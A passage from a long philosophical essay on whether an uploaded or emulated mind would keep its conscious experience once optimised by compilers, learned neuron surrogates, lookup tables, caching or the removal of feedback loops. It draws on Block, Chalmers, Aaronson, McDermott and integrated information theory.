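He may well be right, but none of these tests could show it. Shiu and colleagues measured which neurons fired and what flies did, and other teams have looked mostly at movement. Chalmers's argument doesn't help either, because the simulated neurons do not have the same inputs and outputs as real ones, and a fly makes no judgements about its own experience that we could expect to be accurate.

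### Chemistry that works slowly

The fly model also failed to predict that a cell type called Usnea matters for feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals through neuropeptides, slow chemical messengers that the model leaves out. They suppressed a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, only in the Usnea cells, and this had the same effect as silencing those cells.

*Is the mind a program?*, an online essay, argues that slow chemistry will cause problems for any simplified brain. It cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's account of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries signals between the brain's supporting cells, which affect neurons, and it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and makes animals sleepy. The essay argues that there was no evolutionary pressure to keep the mind's program separate from such details, because the program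 never has to move to different hardware. A simulation that included all of them might be too large to run.

Commenters on the essay were not convinced. One suggested that changes in ATP might be noise, or that a little extra code could replace their effect. Another thought an emulation would be good enough if it differed from the person no more than a very bad night's sleep would change them. The author replied that each mechanism may be unimportant, but there are so many that at least one probably matters.

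The objection seems stronger against existing models than against replacing neurons in general. If a chemical affects when neurons fire, an exact replacement has to reproduce that effect, but any calculation that gives the right result will do. Chalmers's chips handle chemical signals as well as electrical ones, and he would replace the supporting cells too if they played a part. If a chemical changed experience without changing what any neuron did, the person could never notice or mention the difference, and Chalmers's argument counts against that possibility.

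In practice, slow effects are easy to miss. The 2021 network uses only the last 153 milliseconds of input, and the memories in Spieler's version normally last between 1 and 150 milliseconds. Sleepiness builds up over a day, and 16 hours is about 376,000 times as long as the network's window. An emulation made from such neurons might pass a test lasting a few seconds but never get tired. It might also talk normally for an hour after losing the chemistry that changes its moods, and a programmer who compared only spikes would have no reason to suspect a problem.

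## An uploaded mind rewritten to use less computing

Replacing neurons one at a time preserves the signals between them, but a thought experiment from online discussions of uploading drops that requirement. Engineers scan a woman's brain and turn it into a program. They then optimise the program to use less processor time and memory while keeping its outputs the same for every possible input. The optimised program says "I'm conscious" and "I see red" whenever the woman would have. The question is whether someone who knows how the engineers made it should believe what it says.

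### What an optimiser could do with a secret

The argument for doubt is that people who give the same answers can differ in what they know and imagine, so perhaps they can also differ in what they experience. For example, a man who can communicate only by typing on a terminal might know a secret that he would never reveal, whatever anyone asked. Nobody at the other end could distinguish him from a man who doesn't know the secret. Nor could they distinguish someone who can picture four-dimensional objects from someone who can't, but who knows enough mathematics to answer every question about them.

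A brain scan or a long pause might reveal the man's secret even if his typed words do not, but an optimiser preserves only the outputs that its users specify. If the man were an upload and the engineers specified only his typed words, the secret would never affect an output, and the optimiser could delete it to save memory. He would type the same words but no longer know the secret. So an optimiser can remove at least one kind of mental state without changing behaviour.

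Experience would be harder to remove, because it seems to affect behaviour all the time. People wince, complain and take painkillers because something hurts. An optimiser couldn't just delete the pain, as it could the secret, but would have to replace it with something that had the same effects and needed less computing.

### The dilemma

In a later version of the thought experiment, the computer makes the changes itself while the upload is running. It records the signals going into and out of a fragment of the simulated brain, trains a smaller and faster network to produce the same outputs, and swaps it in. The company that runs the upload might not even mention this, since the upload behaves as before and a tenfold speedup is profitable. This leads to a dilemma:

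1. If we allow every change that preserves behaviour, we seem to allow a program that says it is conscious and isn't.
2. If we forbid all such changes, we rule out what ordinary software does to almost every program.
3. So we have to allow some and forbid others, and nobody has a principled way to tell which.

The first step requires a program that would match the woman in every possible conversation and still have no experience. Pelczar, who thinks that input-output behaviour is enough for experience, would deny that such a program is possible. People sometimes support the first step by imagining that engineers shrink the upload until it only prints "I'm conscious", but that program couldn't discuss the woman's childhood, so it doesn't preserve her behaviour.

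### What compilers change

Compilers translate what a programmer writes into instructions for a processor, and most of them also optimise the program. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, comes with a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's observable behaviour, which means its inputs and outputs, a few specially marked operations, and whether and how it ends. Observable behaviour excludes running time and memory use. *Where Did My Variable Go?* (Assaiante and Di Luna, 2022) points out that compilers can deeply alter everything between these observable events.

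A short program shows how. It receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and runs these lines:

1. *k* = 4 × 5
2. *u* = (*a* + *b*) × *k*
3. *v* = *a* + *b*
4. *v* = *v* + 1
5. *v* = *v* + 1
6. *v* = *v* + 1
7. Output *u* + *v*

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the output is 108. A compiler can make the following changes, each on top of the last.

| Change | Values computed, in order | Operations |
|---|---|---|
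| None | 20, 5, 100, 5, 6, 7, 8, 108 | 8 |
| Work out 4 × 5 in advance | 5, 100, 5, 6, 7, 8, 108 | 7 |
| Reuse *a* + *b* | 5, 100, 6, 7, 8, 108 | 6 |
| Merge the three additions of 1 | 5, 100, 8, 108 | 4 |
| Compute *v* before *u* | 5, 8, 100, 108 | 4 |
| Simplify to 21 × (*a* + *b*) + 3 | 5, 105, 108 | 3 |

*Optimizations in C++ Compilers*, in Communications of the ACM, lists the first two changes as standard. After both, the program still produces every value that depends on its inputs, but it computes 5 only once. Merging the additions removes 6 and 7. Kell and Stinnett (2024) use the same example in *Source-Level Debugging of Compiler-Optimised Code* and ask whether a tool that reports every change to a variable should now report one change or three. Reordering keeps all the remaining values, but 8 now comes before 100. The last change removes *u* and *v* and introduces 105, a value that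 the original program never produced.

Compilers can also remove much longer computations. In *When compilers surprise you* (2025), Matt Godbolt describes a loop that adds up the whole numbers below *n*. If *n* is 8, its running totals are 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21 and 28. The compiler GCC adds the numbers in pairs, so the totals become 1, 6, 15 and 28. Another compiler, Clang, replaces the loop with a version of the formula *n*(*n* − 1)/2, and its instructions produce 7, 6, 42, 21, 29 and 28. If *n* is a million, the loop performs about a million additions, while the formula still takes six operations.

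The programmer may never find out which algorithm the computer runs. In *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025), Godbolt shows a compiler reducing four differently written functions to the same form. Source code that faithfully describes a brain therefore doesn't guarantee that the computer follows that description, so anyone who thinks experience depends on the algorithm has to look at the instructions the processor carries out.

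Rounding limits some of these changes. Computers usually round quantities such as a neuron's voltage to a fixed number of digits, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A compiler may therefore regroup a long sum of whole numbers but will normally leave a sum of voltages in its original order. Engineers can remove this restriction to gain speed, but a slightly different voltage could change when a neuron fires, and the upload might then behave differently.

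### Making the neurons' signals count as outputs

An upload could refuse all compiler optimisation, but it would run more slowly. Programs compiled by GCC without optimisation generally run about half as fast as CompCert's, which are themselves slower than those GCC produces at even its first level of optimisation. The upload's instructions might still be reordered, because many modern processors do this as they run a program. The second step of the dilemma therefore seems right.

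An obvious compromise is to allow any change that leaves every simulated neuron sending the same signals. The replacement argument supports this, since the rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before. But an ordinary compiler handles simulated neurons like any other code. If two of them started in the same state and always received the same inputs, an optimiser could compute one and use the result for both.

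Programmers can already prevent this in C by marking a variable as "volatile", which requires the compiler to carry out every read and write of it, in order. These reads and writes are the specially marked operations in CompCert's definition of observable behaviour. If engineers made each neuron's spikes volatile, the compiler could simplify the calculation inside a neuron but would have to preserve every spike. They would need to choose the compiler carefully, because CompCert's manual cites a test of 13 compilers, all of which mishandled volatile variables in some situations.

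Engineers can partly resolve the dilemma by making a compiler preserve a mind at whatever level of detail they specify, although preserving more detail makes the mind run slower. But they have no reason to be confident that they have specified the right level.

### Swapping in learned fragments

Learned fragments raise a further problem because they have only matched the original in tests, whereas a compiler's changes are meant to be correct for every input. In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate detailed models of three types of human neuron. On one computer, the detailed simulation took about ten hours to produce 10,000 voltage recordings, and the network took about ten seconds. The network's spike counts were off by 12% to 19%, depending on the cell type, and in about 2% of cases it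 predicted no spikes when the detailed model fired.

The detailed models differed from real neurons by more than that, with spike-count errors of 35% to 50%, so the network is not the main source of error. But an existing upload would presumably care about matching the program they ran on yesterday. The network also couldn't go straight into a running brain, because it takes a whole stretch of input current and returns the whole voltage recording, whereas in a brain a neuron's later inputs depend partly on its own earlier spikes.

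Engineers can also simplify a neuron model by mathematical analysis instead of training. *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models* (Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues, 2020) reduced a model of a rat neuron from 642 compartments to 50. In the reduced model, synapses on different branches that affect the cell body equally share one location, but each keeps its own timing. Simulating 50 seconds of activity took 69 seconds instead of 2,906, and the cell fired 11.3 times a second instead of 11.8.

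In his early essay *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argued that a "good enough" model of each unit should give the whole brain the same general behaviour, because brain states are stable against small disturbances. This is plausible, since real neurons are noisy too. But "the same general behaviour" is a looser standard than the one in the thought experiment, and each swap that meets it could make the upload a little less like the original person.

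Larger fragments could lose more of what happens inside them. *HiPreNets* (2025) describes a network that predicts the state of a simulated system five seconds ahead in one step. The ordinary method takes 5,000 small steps and 238 times as long. The network produces none of the states in between, so it is useful only to someone who needs the final state. If engineers replaced a patch of visual cortex with a similar network, it might send the right signals to the rest of the brain without most of the activity that used to produce them.

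### Would it have to be conscious to act the same?

Some people reply that anything that acts like us in all possible situations has our experience. Ordinary pretending doesn't refute this, because a pretender would probably act differently in some situations. Suppose two people scream whenever someone presses a button, but one is in pain and the other enjoys the feeling and is pretending. The pretender would probably act differently if offered the chance to disconnect the button.

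The reply still needs support. The replacement argument doesn't provide it, because that argument fails once engineers have replaced everything that produces reports about experience. Someone could accept the reply as a law of nature, as Pelczar does, but they would then have to say the same about a machine that only looks up stored answers.

Another reply is that consciousness must affect behaviour, so removing it would change what the upload does. On this view, if the upload behaved the same without it, consciousness never did anything, which is very hard to believe.

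The loop that adds up numbers is a counterexample to this. Each running total helps to cause the next one, and so the final answer. If something altered a total halfway through, the answer would be wrong. Yet Clang's version gets the same answer without most of the totals. Similarly, pain could be a cause of what the woman says, even if an optimised program could say the same things without it.

### Would efficient code keep a model of what it reports?

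A more promising reply is that optimising to save memory should preserve something that tracks the apple's colour. The box has to answer any question about the apple in front of it, such as whether it is ripe or matches the curtains. Storing a separate answer to every possible question would take far more memory than keeping a representation of the apple and working the answers out. So the box should still use that representation to produce the words "I see red".

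This seems right about the apple but less convincing about experience, because a camera also tracks colour, and most people don't think a camera sees red the way we do. The important question is whether the optimiser would preserve whatever makes the colour felt. People have much less to say about that, beyond remarking that red is vivid, hard to describe, and something they can't explain to anyone who has never seen it. A fairly small routine might produce such remarks, much as the early chatbot ELIZA kept conversations going by turning people's statements into questions.

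On the other hand, reports of experience are tied to much other behaviour. Someone with a headache can compare it with last week's, notice that it gets worse on the stairs, and decide that it isn't bad enough to cancel dinner. A routine that produced only stock remarks couldn't do this. The optimised program would need a detailed record of how strong the headache is and how it changes. A defender of the reply could say that having a headache is simply having such a record and using it in all these ways, but this gives people who don't already accept the claim no reason to do so.

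### Thoughts that nobody asks about

The last reply is that an optimiser can't remove a thought, because someone could always ask about it. Suppose an upload called Tom thinks about his grandmother's kitchen while washing up, and nobody asks what he is thinking. Without that thought, Tom would have answered differently if asked, so the optimiser would not have preserved his behaviour for every possible input.

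Programmers face a version of this problem when they use a debugger, a tool for stopping a program and inspecting its variables. They expect to see the variables they wrote, even if the compiler has removed them. *Debugging Optimized Code with Dynamic Deoptimization* (Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar, 1992) describes a system that solves this for the programming language Self. The program runs in its optimised form until the programmer asks to inspect it, and the system then rebuilds the state the original program would have been in. The system can do this only at certain points in the program, but the programmer can't detect this restriction.

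Kell and Stinnett give an example of how a debugger can rebuild a missing value. A program uses a counter, *i*, to step through a list of four-byte items. The compiler drops the counter and keeps only the address of the current item. If the list starts at address 1,000 and the current item is at 1,012, the debugger can work out that *i* would have been (1,012 − 1,000)/4 = 3. It calculates this value only when someone asks for it, and until then the value isn't stored anywhere. According to *On-Stack Replacement à la Carte* (2017), a similar method recovered the vast majority of the simple variables that debuggers might otherwise misreport in well-known C programs.

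An optimised Tom might work in the same way. Asking "What are you thinking about?" takes about a second, which is long enough for a fast computer to work out what the original Tom would have been thinking. The optimised Tom would then sincerely say that he had been thinking about the kitchen for the past minute.

The reply therefore shows only that the program has to keep enough information to rebuild the thought, because, as Kell and Stinnett note, a debugger can't recover a value that depended on an input the program has discarded. The thought need not occur unless someone asks about it. Thoughts with many consequences are probably less likely to be removed. If remembering the kitchen makes Tom sad, and the sadness changes how he speaks to his daughter an hour later, the program has to produce all of those effects, and it may take the least computing to produce the thought when he would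 have had it. Idle thoughts seem the most likely to be removed, and they make up a good deal of human experience.

### What a global workspace theory would require

The engineers could use a theory of consciousness to decide which internal events to preserve. According to global workspace theory, these are the competition between modules and the broadcast of information to all of them.

An optimiser might well remove the broadcast. Suppose a mind has 20 modules, and only three of them use the information that the kettle is boiling. Sending it to the other 17 wastes computing. A more efficient program would leave the information in memory and let each module fetch it when needed. The modules might also disappear, because compilers often copy the code for one function into the places that use it and then simplify the combined code.

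The rewritten program still has a global workspace if we read the theory as requiring only that information be available to every module, but not if the information must actually reach them all, even though the program behaves exactly as before. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* that versions of the theory differ in how fine-grained their requirements are, and that every view they consider can be satisfied in fairly trivial ways.

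In Schwitzgebel's example, a self-driving car would meet the simplest version's criteria if it had several input and output modules, a memory store and a central hub connecting them. On that version, engineers could drastically simplify an upload and still keep it conscious by leaving a hub in place. But the upload might then have no more claim to human-like experience than the car does.

### What a higher-order theory would require

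Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. An optimiser would have to preserve this self-monitoring, but it could drop the broadcast that global workspace theory requires. There would also be a reason to drop the self-monitoring, because it duplicates information. If one part of the program represents a red apple and another represents that the mind is seeing a red apple, much of the information is stored twice, and compilers routinely remove this kind of duplication. The upload could still say "I'm seeing red" by consulting the one representation that remains.

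Different versions of the theory would protect different things:

- Hakwan Lau's version has a mechanism that judges whether a sensory signal is real or just noise. If the upload lived in a simulated world where the answer was always "real", a compiler could replace the whole mechanism with that answer.
- Richard Brown's version doesn't require the lower-level state to exist at all. An optimiser could remove the perception of the apple, provided it kept the representation of perceiving one.
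- Michael Graziano's version is based on a simplified model of the mind's own attention, so that model would have to stay.

Here too the requirement may be too easy to meet. Schwitzgebel notes that any machine that can read its own memory arguably represents its own processing. If that were enough for consciousness, practically no optimisation could remove it, but most computers would already be conscious. Higher-order theorists who want to avoid that conclusion have to say what kind of self-representation counts, and engineers can't use the theory until then.

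Global workspace theories and higher-order theories can also imply different answers about whether the same rewrite preserves experience. As Schwitzgebel observes, a system could have a global workspace without higher-order representations, or the reverse. Cautious engineers could preserve both by treating the broadcasts and the self-monitoring as outputs that the rewrite must reproduce, as they could with the spikes.

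An optimiser that followed both theories might still remove some of the upload's experience. People disagree about whether we experience things we aren't attending to, such as the feeling of our feet in our shoes. If we do, most of that experience probably never enters a workspace, and the mind may not represent it in any detail either, so the optimiser could remove it. The upload would be unlikely to notice, because whenever it wondered about its feet, it would attend to them and find the feeling there.

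## Answers looked up instead of worked out

An optimiser with plenty of memory can also work out answers in advance, store them, and look them up when needed. Programmers often do this on a small scale. A program that keeps multiplying whole numbers from 1 to 100 can store all 10,000 products and look them up instead of multiplying. If engineers could do the same for a whole mind, the mind would compute almost nothing, and it is hard to see where its thinking would take place.

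### Block's machine

In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that holds a typed conversation in this way for an hour. Its programmers list every string of sentences that people could type in that time and keep those in which one side's replies make sense. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then does the following:

1. A judge types a sentence, A.
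2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence.
4. They carry on like this until the hour is up.

Block thinks the same method could control a robot. Sense organs can distinguish only a limited number of inputs in a given time, so in principle programmers could list every possible sequence of inputs and store a movement for each.

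He concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the only intelligence it shows is its programmers'. By intelligence he means thought or reason. He is arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine can do that without thinking, so he infers that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

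Others have gone further and drawn conclusions about experience, and most of them think the machine would feel nothing. Pelczar's law of nature implies that the robot would feel something, because it would have the same sensory and motor signals as a person. The law doesn't cover the typing machine, which has neither kind of signal.

### How large the table would be

Suppose the machine knows 20,000 words and has to reply to any history of 1,000 words. There are 20,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of histories is

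20,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰¹.

The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table for histories of only 19 words would already have more entries than that.

Most of these histories are gibberish, but a table that matches a person for every possible input has to include them, since a person would say something in reply to gibberish. Even without them, the table would be too large. Block's rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences gives 10⁷⁵⁰ histories of 50 sentences. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the index can omit the machine's own replies, because the judge's remarks already determine them. If the machine contributes half the words, this halves the exponent of the full count, to about 2,150. McDermott also estimates that a judge limited to 500 characters, mostly in common words, has about 10³⁶⁷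 possible opening remarks.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber calculated that the laws of physics would limit a machine that looks up memorized answers to a conversation of a few seconds at most. He explains this result in a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

### Whether the size matters

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) how a lookup table of replies grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Doubling the history from 1,000 to 2,000 words increases the table from 10⁴³⁰¹ entries to 10⁸⁶⁰². A program that remembers the conversation and works out its replies might need only about twice as much memory.

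Aaronson connects this with an old dispute over John Searle's argument that a program could converse perfectly and understand nothing. Many critics replied that Searle had encouraged people to imagine something as simple as a lookup table. They agreed that such a table wouldn't understand anything, but said this was irrelevant because it couldn't exist. A compact program that converses as well as a person, they said, would have to represent concepts, learn and reason, since otherwise nobody could explain how it works with so little memory.

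Aaronson observes that if this reply is right, the difference between exponential and slower growth has "metaphysical significance". Two programs could behave identically, and the compact one would be conscious because it was compact. He finds the idea extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. He claims only that anyone who says no computer could pass for a person in conversation has to argue about resources, because a big enough lookup table could do it.

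The obvious objection is that a practical limit can't settle a question of principle. If only behaviour matters for experience, the lookup table would have experience, and pointing out that nobody could build one doesn't defend this view. Block makes a similar point about intelligence, saying that his machine only has to be logically possible. He adds that it might even fit inside a head if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible. He also considers redefining intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly without an exponentially growing search. Adopting this definition would concede his main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. It might also exclude people, since human brains may only put off exponential growth for long enough, rather than avoid it altogether.

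A program's compactness seems more useful as evidence of consciousness than as part of what consciousness is. A lookup table that covered an hour of sensible conversation would be too large to exist, so any real system that can talk sensibly for that long must be working out most of its replies. That is a good reason to credit it with something like thought, but a weaker reason to credit it with experience, because a compact program might keep a detailed record of a headache without feeling one. The table's size also means that no optimiser could turn an entire upload into one by accident, which should at least reassure engineers.

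### Where the thinking went

In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks where a lookup table that responds like a human could have come from. Even a table covering 20 remarks of ten words each, in a simplified English of 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries, and almost any table of that size filled at random would produce nonsense. The obvious way to get the right one is to run a model of a human brain on every possible history of inputs and record its responses. The table's remarks about consciousness would then come from a conscious process, much as remarks heard over a mobile phone come from the person at the other end.

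Building the table would involve running an enormous number of people. Yudkowsky adds that some would be in extreme pain, and most would go mad because their inputs would have nothing to do with their actions. If someone instead picked the right table from a vast number of random ones, whatever guided the choice would have done the thinking. Someone might also pick it by pure luck, and he thinks that table would not be conscious. Block similarly says that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one people had written.

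McDermott thinks the table might have a mind. He leaves phenomenal consciousness aside and argues about beliefs and other mental states. He shows that a compiler could turn a program that models Aunt Bertha into the table by a series of standard changes. The compiler replaces the instruction "read the remark and react to it" with a separate branch for each possible remark. Within a branch the remark is fixed, so the compiler can work out Bertha's reaction in advance and keep only the words she would type. It then does the same for each later remark until the branches cover the whole hour of conversation. The original program stores the name of Bertha's husband, Herb, as one of her beliefs, while the finished table stores no beliefs but has "Herb" in every branch where somebody asks for the name. McDermott finds no plausible point at which Bertha's mental states would vanish during these changes,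 so he concludes that the table has whatever mental states the program had.

The lack of a sharp boundary is weak support for this, as it was when engineers merged artificial neurons into larger and larger devices. McDermott also calls the compiler's changes mindless, but to compute Bertha's reply to a remark, the compiler has to run her program on that remark or do something equivalent. The thinking then happens during compiling instead of during the conversation, and a computational functionalist should presumably expect any experience to happen then too.

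Using the table does not seem to repeat any experience that occurred while it was being compiled. Suppose the compiler works out on Monday that Bertha would complain about her knee after a certain series of remarks, and a judge types those remarks on Friday. To work out the complaint, the compiler runs Bertha's program through the states in which her knee hurts. On Friday the machine only matches text and prints a sentence, as it would if the sentence were about the weather. If a hundred judges typed the same remarks, the complaint would appear a hundred times, but the only computation that resembles pain would still be the one done on Monday.

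In *Re*, a post to a mailing list, hal (1999) reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec considered a lookup table as conscious as the program that produced it, because one could recover each from the other. Hal questions whether anyone could recover thoughts that the program would never reveal. Even perfect recovery would not show that the table is conscious, since an optimised program can hold enough information to rebuild a thought without the thought occurring. Moravec's view also leaves unclear why anyone would have to use the table for it to be conscious. Aaronson, in *Can computers become conscious?*, asks whether a table of someone's responses could bring about their consciousness while it "just sit[s] there".

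### Looking up every step

One objection is that computers already run on lookup tables. *Otherwise even a GLUT would be conscious, right?*, an online post, points out that a Turing machine chooses each action from a table of rules, and asks why a larger table should make a conscious system unconscious. One answer is that a Turing machine uses its small table repeatedly, and what it writes at one step affects what it looks up later. Block's machine does one search per reply and keeps only the conversation so far.

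In *Re*, another mailing-list post, Lee Corbin (2008) describes an intermediate case, a machine that has a complete internal state, like an emulation, but looks up each next state instead of computing it. For the ring of four units described earlier, the table would have 16 entries, one of which maps 1, 1, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 1, 0. The machine would go through the same states as the four circuits. Corbin also scrambles the addresses in the table, so that no simple calculation leads from an address to the state stored there. He argues that such a machine would surely not be conscious.

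This is harder to defend than the same verdict on Block's machine. If the rule *F* defines the computation, a table is one way of carrying out *F*, and every state of the emulation still occurs. A computational functionalist who agrees with Corbin has to say that how the machine gets from one state to the next also matters, and so must compare systems in finer detail than their complete states.

### A mind that stores some of its results

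A real optimiser would store only results likely to be needed again, which programmers call caching. People do something similar with practised skills. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) gives the example of a child multiplying 771 by 81. She knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56 and uses this to work out that 771 times 8 is 6,168. She then puts a zero on the end to get 61,680, and adds 771 to get 62,451. If she had memorised all 81,000 products of a three-digit and a two-digit number, she could have recalled the answer without working anything out.

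Suppose an upload called Ruth lives in a simulated house, where her front door can look exactly the same on different mornings. The first time she sees the door, the program simulates a patch of her visual cortex for a fifth of a second, or 2,000 steps. Neurons in the patch signal back and forth, and the patch sends signals to the rest of her brain indicating that the door is red and chipped near the handle. The program stores the patch's starting state, everything the patch received and sent during those steps, and its final state.

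On a later morning, the patch is in the same state and starts receiving the same signals. The program sends the stored outputs at the right steps, checking each input as it arrives. After the last step it loads the stored final state, and the patch carries on as normal. If an input differs partway through, the program goes back to the start and computes the steps it skipped, which a fast enough computer could do before the next output is due. Ruth says the same things about the door on both mornings, but on the later one the neurons in the patch don't exchange any signals while she looks at the door.

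A whole patch would very rarely repeat exactly, because its state depends on so much of what has happened before. Engineers would be tempted to accept near matches, but then the cache would no longer preserve Ruth's behaviour. She might, for example, fail to notice a new chip in the paint.

If the looked-up answers exactly match the ones the neurons would have worked out, someone who identifies the mind with its input-output function will say that Ruth has the same experience on both mornings. Someone who identifies it with the algorithm has to decide which steps belong to the algorithm. If only the signals between patches matter, nothing relevant has changed. If the signals between neurons inside the patch matter too, part of the process is missing on the second morning, and Ruth might describe a red door without fully experiencing the red.

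In that case her experience would change, without her noticing, whenever the program switched between computing answers and looking them up. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument counts against this if the cache replaces only a small part of her processing, but not if it covers everything that produces her judgements about her experience.

A cache could cover her whole brain if her owner restarted her every morning from the same saved state, in the same simulated bedroom. As long as the program used no fresh random numbers, her first minute awake would be the same 600,000 steps each day. The program could compute them once, then on later days play back her movements and load the state she reaches at the end of the minute. After 100 mornings, someone who identifies her with her algorithm would probably say she had lived through that minute once, while someone who identifies her with her input-output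 function would say 100 times. If she always woke with a headache, the first person could recommend the cache to spare her 99 minutes of pain, although she would still remember the headache every morning and might well ask for relief.

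## Feedback loops removed from a network

An optimiser could also remove the feedback loops from the network that computes a mind's responses. In a recurrent network, a unit's signal can travel round a loop and affect the same unit later, whereas in a feedforward network signals pass only once from input to output. The brain has many feedback loops, and according to some theories, consciousness requires them. If one of those theories is right, removing an upload's loops could end its experience without changing its behaviour.

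### Unfolding a loop

In the ring of four units described earlier, each unit copies the one before it, so signals travel in a loop. Engineers can remove the loop by building a new row of four units for every step. In each new row, B copies A from the previous row, C copies B, D copies C, and A copies D. If the first row is 1, 1, 0, 0, the second is 0, 1, 1, 0 and the third is 0, 0, 1, 1. The ring would go through the same states, but in this version signals only move forward from one row to the next.

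Feedback loops can be removed from any network that updates in steps by a method called unfolding. Each step gets its own layer of units, which also receives the inputs that would have arrived at that step. The unfolded network can run for only as many steps as it has layers. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch write in *Consciousness* that it generally needs many more units than the original. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, unfolding an emulation of 86 billion neurons would require 860 trillion simulated neurons for one second of model time, and about 2 × 10²⁴ for an 80-year life.

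The extra hardware doesn't make the mind any faster. Layer 10,000 can't run until layer 9,999 has finished, just as step 10,000 couldn't run until step 9,999 had finished in the original network. The engineers could use the idle layers to run other emulations a few steps behind, but each emulation would still go through the same number of steps.

### When removing a loop saves time

Some loops have a much faster replacement. Suppose a program must check whether a list of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of ones. A loop can do this with one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips whenever the next bit is 1. After 1,024 updates, the memory holds 1 if the number of ones was odd. Unfolding the loop produces a chain of 1,024 units, each of which can run only after the one before it.

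A tree of two-input gates is faster. Each gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. In the first layer, 512 gates each take two bits. In the second, 256 gates combine those results in pairs, and this continues until a single gate gives the answer. The tree has 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 gates in ten layers, and all the gates in a layer work at once. If a gate takes as long as one update of the loop, the tree is about 100 times faster.

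This works because it doesn't matter how the inputs are grouped. If ⊕ is a gate's operation, (*a* ⊕ *b*) ⊕ *c* = *a* ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *c*). A programmer could try the same approach on any loop by recording what each input would do to every possible state and combining these records in pairs. This is easy for the list of bits, because the memory has only two states and each input either keeps or swaps them. But a record for the ring of four units needs 16 entries, and one for a network of 1,000 on-off units needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The method is therefore useless for a whole mind unless a brain's dynamics turn out to have some similarly simple structure.

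The tree also needs all the bits at the start. If they arrive one per second, the loop finishes almost as soon as the last one comes in, and the tree can't finish much sooner. Most of a mind's inputs arrive over time, and what someone sees next depends partly on what they have just done.

Shortcuts seem more likely inside small parts of a brain. If engineers replaced a patch of visual cortex with a trained feedforward network, the network could skip most of what the patch's loops did, much as the tree skips steps that the loop carries out. For example, after 700 bits, the loop's memory shows whether those bits contained an odd number of ones, which no gate in the tree computes.

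### Integrated information theory

According to Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out a recent version. The theory's proponents start with features that every experience is supposed to have and look for physical features that match them. For example, they reason that an experience is a single whole, so its physical basis must also be a whole that can't be divided without changing how it affects itself.

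To measure this, researchers calculate how much each way of cutting a system into parts weakens the connection between the system's present state and its own causes and effects. The cut that weakens this connection least, relative to the most it could have, determines the system's integrated information, φₛ. If some cut makes no difference, φₛ is zero and the system as a whole is not conscious.

The theory applies a similar test to the parts of a system. For the effect of one part on another, the formula is

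φ = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the probability that the effect follows from the part's present state, and *q* is the probability after the cut. In the ring, if A is on, B will certainly be on at the next step, so *p* is 1. With the link cut, B is as likely to be off as on, so *q* is ½ and φ is 1. If B had ignored A, *p* and *q* would be equal and φ would be zero. Adding up such values for all the parts of a system, and for the ways in which their causes and effects overlap, gives a total called Φ, which the theory identifies with the amount of consciousness.

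A purely feedforward network has no integrated information. Tononi and Koch explain that nothing inside the network affects its input layer, and its output layer affects nothing else inside it. Neither layer can therefore belong to a whole that acts on itself. Once we set these two layers aside, the same is true of the next layers in, and so on until none are left.

According to IIT, a loop alone is not enough for much consciousness either. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), an earlier version of the same paper, a ring of six slightly noisy units has a Φ of 7.65, while six units with richer and more varied connections have a Φ of 6,747.

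The paper also compares three circuits that count coins for a tollbooth. Each has three on-off units and moves to the next of its eight states when a coin arrives, and the eighth coin opens the gate. The circuits go through corresponding states in the same order, but they don't all use the same on-off pattern for each count, so their units must affect one another differently. One circuit has a Φ of 21.01 and another 3.64. In the third, one unit affects the other two but they don't affect it, so the circuit's φₛ is zero and it splits into two smaller systems, each with little consciousness.

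According to the theory, an optimiser could therefore change a system's experience just by choosing a more convenient code for its states. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, Jake Hanson and Sara Walker take a network of three gates that has feedback and a Φ above zero, and relabel its eight states so that it needs no feedback between units. For instance, they divide the states into two groups of four that alternate at every step, so a unit that records the current group only has to flip each time, whatever the other units are doing.

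Functionalists could disagree about whether removing a network's feedback loops changes its computation. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) distinguishes a description of a system's overall states from a finer one that includes how the system encodes them. Removing the feedback recodes the states, which changes only the finer description. The paper tentatively suggests that functionalists originally had the coarser description in mind, in which case the recoding would not affect experience.

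### A computer that simulates four units

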